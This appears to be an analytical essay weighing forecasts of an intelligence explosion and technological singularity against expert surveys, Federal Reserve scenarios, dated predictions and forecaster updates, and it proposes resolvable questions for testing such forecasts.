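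The number of robots in car factories is weak evidence for or against an intelligence explosion. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as it is ready, without waiting for other employers to buy it. Slow robot adoption would delay MacAskill and Moorhouse's industrial explosion, but it would not necessarily delay the intelligence explosion that comes first.

Weak productivity growth is evidence against the claims that automation is already transforming the economy and that Nordhaus's singularity is close. It is much weaker evidence about what AI can do. If a system could do half of a firm's work but the firm used it only to write emails, productivity would hardly change. It would also hardly change if AI greatly accelerated research at a few companies that had not yet sold the results.

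Upchurch's argument about people's power applies to both forecasts. Workers can bargain over how employers use machines, customers can insist on dealing with a person, and governments can tax or restrict a technology. Chalmers also accepts that people could prevent a singularity by deciding not to build more intelligent machines, which he calls a motivational defeater, so Upchurch is right that technology alone does not determine the outcome. But this power is easier to exercise in a workplace than over all AI research. Nurses in one hospital can negotiate limits on automation there even if other hospitals have none. A country that stops its own AI research does not prevent an intelligence explosion elsewhere. Fear of falling behind also gives countries a reason not to stop, so people's ability to avoid a singularity does not by itself make one unlikely.

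### The Federal Reserve's scenarios

In November 2026, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh used the term "super intelligence" throughout a speech about AI. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, explains that the Fed calls AI this because an executive order by President Trump requires federal agencies to use the term. A reader who did not know this could easily mistake a speech about productivity and jobs for an official prediction of machines far more intelligent than people.

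Warsh (2026), in *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh*, described three possible outcomes. In the most favourable, AI raises productivity, workers and owners of capital share the gains, and the economy grows persistently faster than its long-run average with nearly full employment. In another, growth is also above average, but machines displace some workers and unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment (quoted at length in Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses*, 2026). In the remaining scenario, AI disappoints investors, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises more sharply. The economy later recovers, but without the expected productivity gains.

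Fed staff produced the scenarios with simplified models. Pringle (2026) reports in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* that Warsh called them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and said the most accurate outcome was probably not among them. He attached no probabilities, so later events cannot prove him wrong. The scenarios still help separate growth from employment, because the first two both have fast growth and differ mainly in what happens to workers. They also include a rise in unemployment caused by AI doing too little.

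Warsh came closest to the singularity forecast when he explained how AI differs from electricity or the internal combustion engine. Those inventions led to decades of further innovation, but they did not automate the search for ideas. He said AI might "supercharge idea generation" and so keep growth substantially above its long-run average. According to EconoTimes, he also cited estimates that American research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by even more.

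Aghion, Jones and Jones put this mechanism into equations, but Warsh described its milder result, in which partly automated research raises growth to a higher steady rate. The American economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year since the middle of the twentieth century. Growth of 5 or 6 per cent would be a remarkable success for the Fed's favourable scenario, but it would still be less than a third of the rate Nordhaus counted as a singularity.

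## Dated predictions and expert surveys

Unlike Warsh's scenarios, many singularity forecasts name a year, which makes them easier to check. Chalmers listed four in 2010, by Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes two more, from Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) discusses a newer one from the State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn. That forecast concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.

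| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity | By 2021 | Failed, and disowned before then |
| Musk, 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single person | End of 2025 | Failed |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all people at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | Open, but loosely worded |
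| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | By 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open, but hard to judge |
| State of AI Report, 2026 | "AGI" | 2027 | Too vague to judge |

Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, so the fact that none was built doesn't show that his odds were wrong. Yudkowsky based the date in his 1996 article on a trend in hardware followed by a speed explosion. He later marked the article obsolete. Chalmers thought software was a bigger obstacle than hardware. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI before 2040, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

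A prediction that is still open is useful only if people can agree on what would fulfil it. AI has proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, yet no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. People could therefore say that Vinge's prediction has already come true if they care mainly about mathematics, but not if they care about whole jobs. Kurzweil expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005, but he gave no unit for measuring it. Lee points out that the State of AI Report does not define AGI, although it grades its own predictions every year. Of the previous year's ten, it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

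Detailed forecasts are easier to check. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027* how AI might develop up to a takeoff in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but thought the takeoff would more likely come later. For example, if the chance is 20 per cent in 2027 and smaller in every other year, 2027 is the most likely year even though the takeoff probably won't happen then. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the estimate to 75 per cent.

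### Forecasting that forecasts will fail

Vinge uses "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction. This seems self-contradictory, because the claim that nobody can forecast anything about a period is itself a forecast about that period.

A forecast of unpredictability is not contradictory if it is limited. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular afternoon three months from now, and can explain in advance why they can't, but they can say that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, a chess player who can't guess Deep Blue's next move can confidently predict that Deep Blue will win. A coherent forecast of unpredictability therefore has to state who will be unable to predict what, and how far ahead.

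The unlimited version, that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, also conflicts with other claims by believers in the singularity. Thorstad describes the singularity as a break after which humanity's fate depends largely on how people interact with machines, which is itself a prediction about that world.

A limited version of Vinge's claim that there is a horizon beyond which we can't predict events is testable. Suppose experienced forecasters make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about the year ahead, each with 80 per cent confidence, and about 800 come true. If only 500 came true in later years, and no method did better than tossing a coin, the forecasters would have reached something like Vinge's horizon.

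AI progress has not become impossible to predict. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same forecasters underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. A larger surprise came in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by then. This miss shows that their model was wrong, but one miss is not enough to show that prediction in general has failed.

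If AI forecasting programs keep improving, the future could become unpredictable to unaided people while machines could still predict some of it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The programs trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 points in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

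### The gap between tasks and occupations

A single forecaster may be unusually bold or cautious, so researchers also survey large groups of experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known of these surveys, which questioned 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any of them better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

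| | 10 per cent chance | 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| All occupations automatable | 2037 | 2116 |

The years 2047 and 2116 come from an average of the respondents' probability curves, although news reports often call them the median answers. Each person gave three combinations of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers before averaging. If three people put the chance of success by 2047 at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, for example, the average for that year is 50 per cent.

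The 69-year gap is strange, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. Different random groups answered the two questions, so no respondent had to contradict themselves. The gap also exceeded sixty years in surveys from 2016 and 2022, so it is not a fluke.

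Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap but suggest several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference could explain the whole gap only if many respondents thought a serious disruption was likely. Respondents may also have forgotten about physical work when answering about tasks, or overlooked the instruction to ignore adoption when answering about occupations.

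The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's work may well give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. Respondents most often named computing and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in science. They were AI researchers, so they may have known the difficulties of their own work better than those of roofing.

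Small changes in wording also had large effects. Respondents put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when they were given a probability and asked for the year, but their answers implied 34 years when they were given a year and asked for the probability. It is therefore unwise to rely on either 2047 or 2116. The 2116 date is also not a forecast of when people will lose their jobs, because it leaves out adoption.

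About 15 per cent of the researchers who received the survey took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that people who had studied in Asia replied less often and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a fuller sample might have given a slightly earlier date. A more basic weakness, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI.

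The respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took about three. The median expert in the later *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was also too cautious, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

### What researchers expect after human-level AI

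Neither date says whether an intelligence explosion will follow. Grace and colleagues therefore asked separately what would happen once high-level machine intelligence existed:

| After high-level machine intelligence | Median probability, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Global technological progress is dramatically faster within 2 years | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at all professions within 2 years | 10% |
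| The same within 30 years | 60% |

The questions about AI becoming vastly better than people come closest to the singularity forecast. The typical respondent thought AI would probably far surpass people eventually, but not suddenly. The 2016 answers were the same, except that the last figure was 50 per cent.

Another question asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly correct at 41 to 60 per cent, but answers varied widely. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), 29 per cent of respondents put the chance above 60 per cent and half put it at 40 per cent or less.

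*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion was possible and when it might come.

### How the answers have moved

The dates predicted in large surveys have moved less than one might expect. The oldest forecast in this table comes from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and the newest from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

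| Year of survey | Milestone | Date with a 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | High-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Machines better at every task | 2061 |
| 2022 | Machines better at every task | 2060 |
| 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| 2026 | AGI, for non-physical work only | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The last two rows report different people's answers to different questions, so they don't show that experts have become more cautious. In the 2026 survey, AGI means a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts put the chance of this before 2100 at 80 per cent, and gave 2050 as the median date if it happens by then. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it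 doesn't, the overall chance reaches 50 per cent in about 2058. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047 under the same condition.

When the institute asked the same people the same question twice, their estimates rose. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 went from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means as important as electricity. The superforecasters' estimate went from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts also expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent success, but METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

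The experts on this panel estimated that 23 per cent of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of events. *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel's first results, misreported this as a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. These differ, because someone who expects 23 per cent of panelists to choose "rapid" could still think it almost impossible that most of them will.

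Surveys about acceleration are smaller. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The experts put the chance at 20 per cent and the superforecasters at 8 per cent. METR later found a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which is well short of threefold and compares one company with its own recent past.

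Professional AI forecasters have moved much further. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave only slightly earlier dates. After METR's assessment, the November update unanimously forecast that, unless people deliberately slowed AI down, 2027 would bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. It also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of the superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and worries that some people are overreacting.

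The condition about a deliberate slowdown may matter. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. If governments or companies did so, a missed date would not show that the forecasters had been wrong about the technology.

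### Patel and Erdil

Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so they gain little from working through random conjectures, but an AI company mainly wants a method that works, whether or not anyone understands why.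 This is a fair point about what companies want, though they still have to pay for the experiments.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind said that the main disagreement was over whether better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, could keep speeding up progress for long. Erdil put the chance of this in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent. According to Patel's summary, Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert, and has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance of the explosion above 50 per cent.

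Erdil has also changed his forecast. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expected it to take about 30 years to automate everything that people can do remotely. Patel still doubts that today's models can replace most office workers. His *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) says that the models lack basic learning abilities and that people who think they could automate all white-collar work are "totally wrong". He nevertheless expects superintelligence soon.

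The next two years will not settle the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo unless an explosion happens. Suppose Kokotajlo gives a 60 per cent chance of an explosion before 2029 and Erdil gives 20 per cent. The absence of an explosion by then would favour Erdil by two to one (80 per cent against 40), and an explosion would favour Kokotajlo by three to one. Their predictions for 2027 are a sharper test, because Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

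### Questions a neutral judge could settle

A question can be clearly defined and still be hard to settle. Nobody can observe, for example, whether a company would rather dismiss all its researchers than give up its AI. The 2026 panel avoids this difficulty by counting AGI as achieved when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists, but the result then depends on who is on the panel. Other questions are easy to settle but are not very informative. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expects leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million in 2025. Anyone could check that figure, but a stock market boom could also produce it.

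A better question about the singularity would test both the mechanism and the result. Will an outside evaluator with full access to an AI company's records confirm all of the following before the end of 2035?

1. AI systems improved their successors through five rounds in a row, and people chose none of the experiments.
2. Each doubling of software efficiency took less time than the last, after correcting for any extra computing power.
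3. Within a month, the final system solved at least 50 of 100 research problems from twenty fields. Specialists had chosen the problems in 2027 and estimated that each would take people at least ten more years.

The third condition is a practical substitute for Chalmers's comparison with a mouse, which no judge could apply. If no company gives an evaluator access, the judge should cancel the question, because a refusal is not evidence that nothing happened.

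Two questions about bookkeeping could test the automation forecast. Will the US Bureau of Labor Statistics count at most half as many bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in May 2035 as in May 2025? And will an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen American firms find that software enters at least 90 per cent of their invoices without human help? The judge should answer these separately, because jobs can disappear for reasons other than automation, and automation does not always eliminate them.
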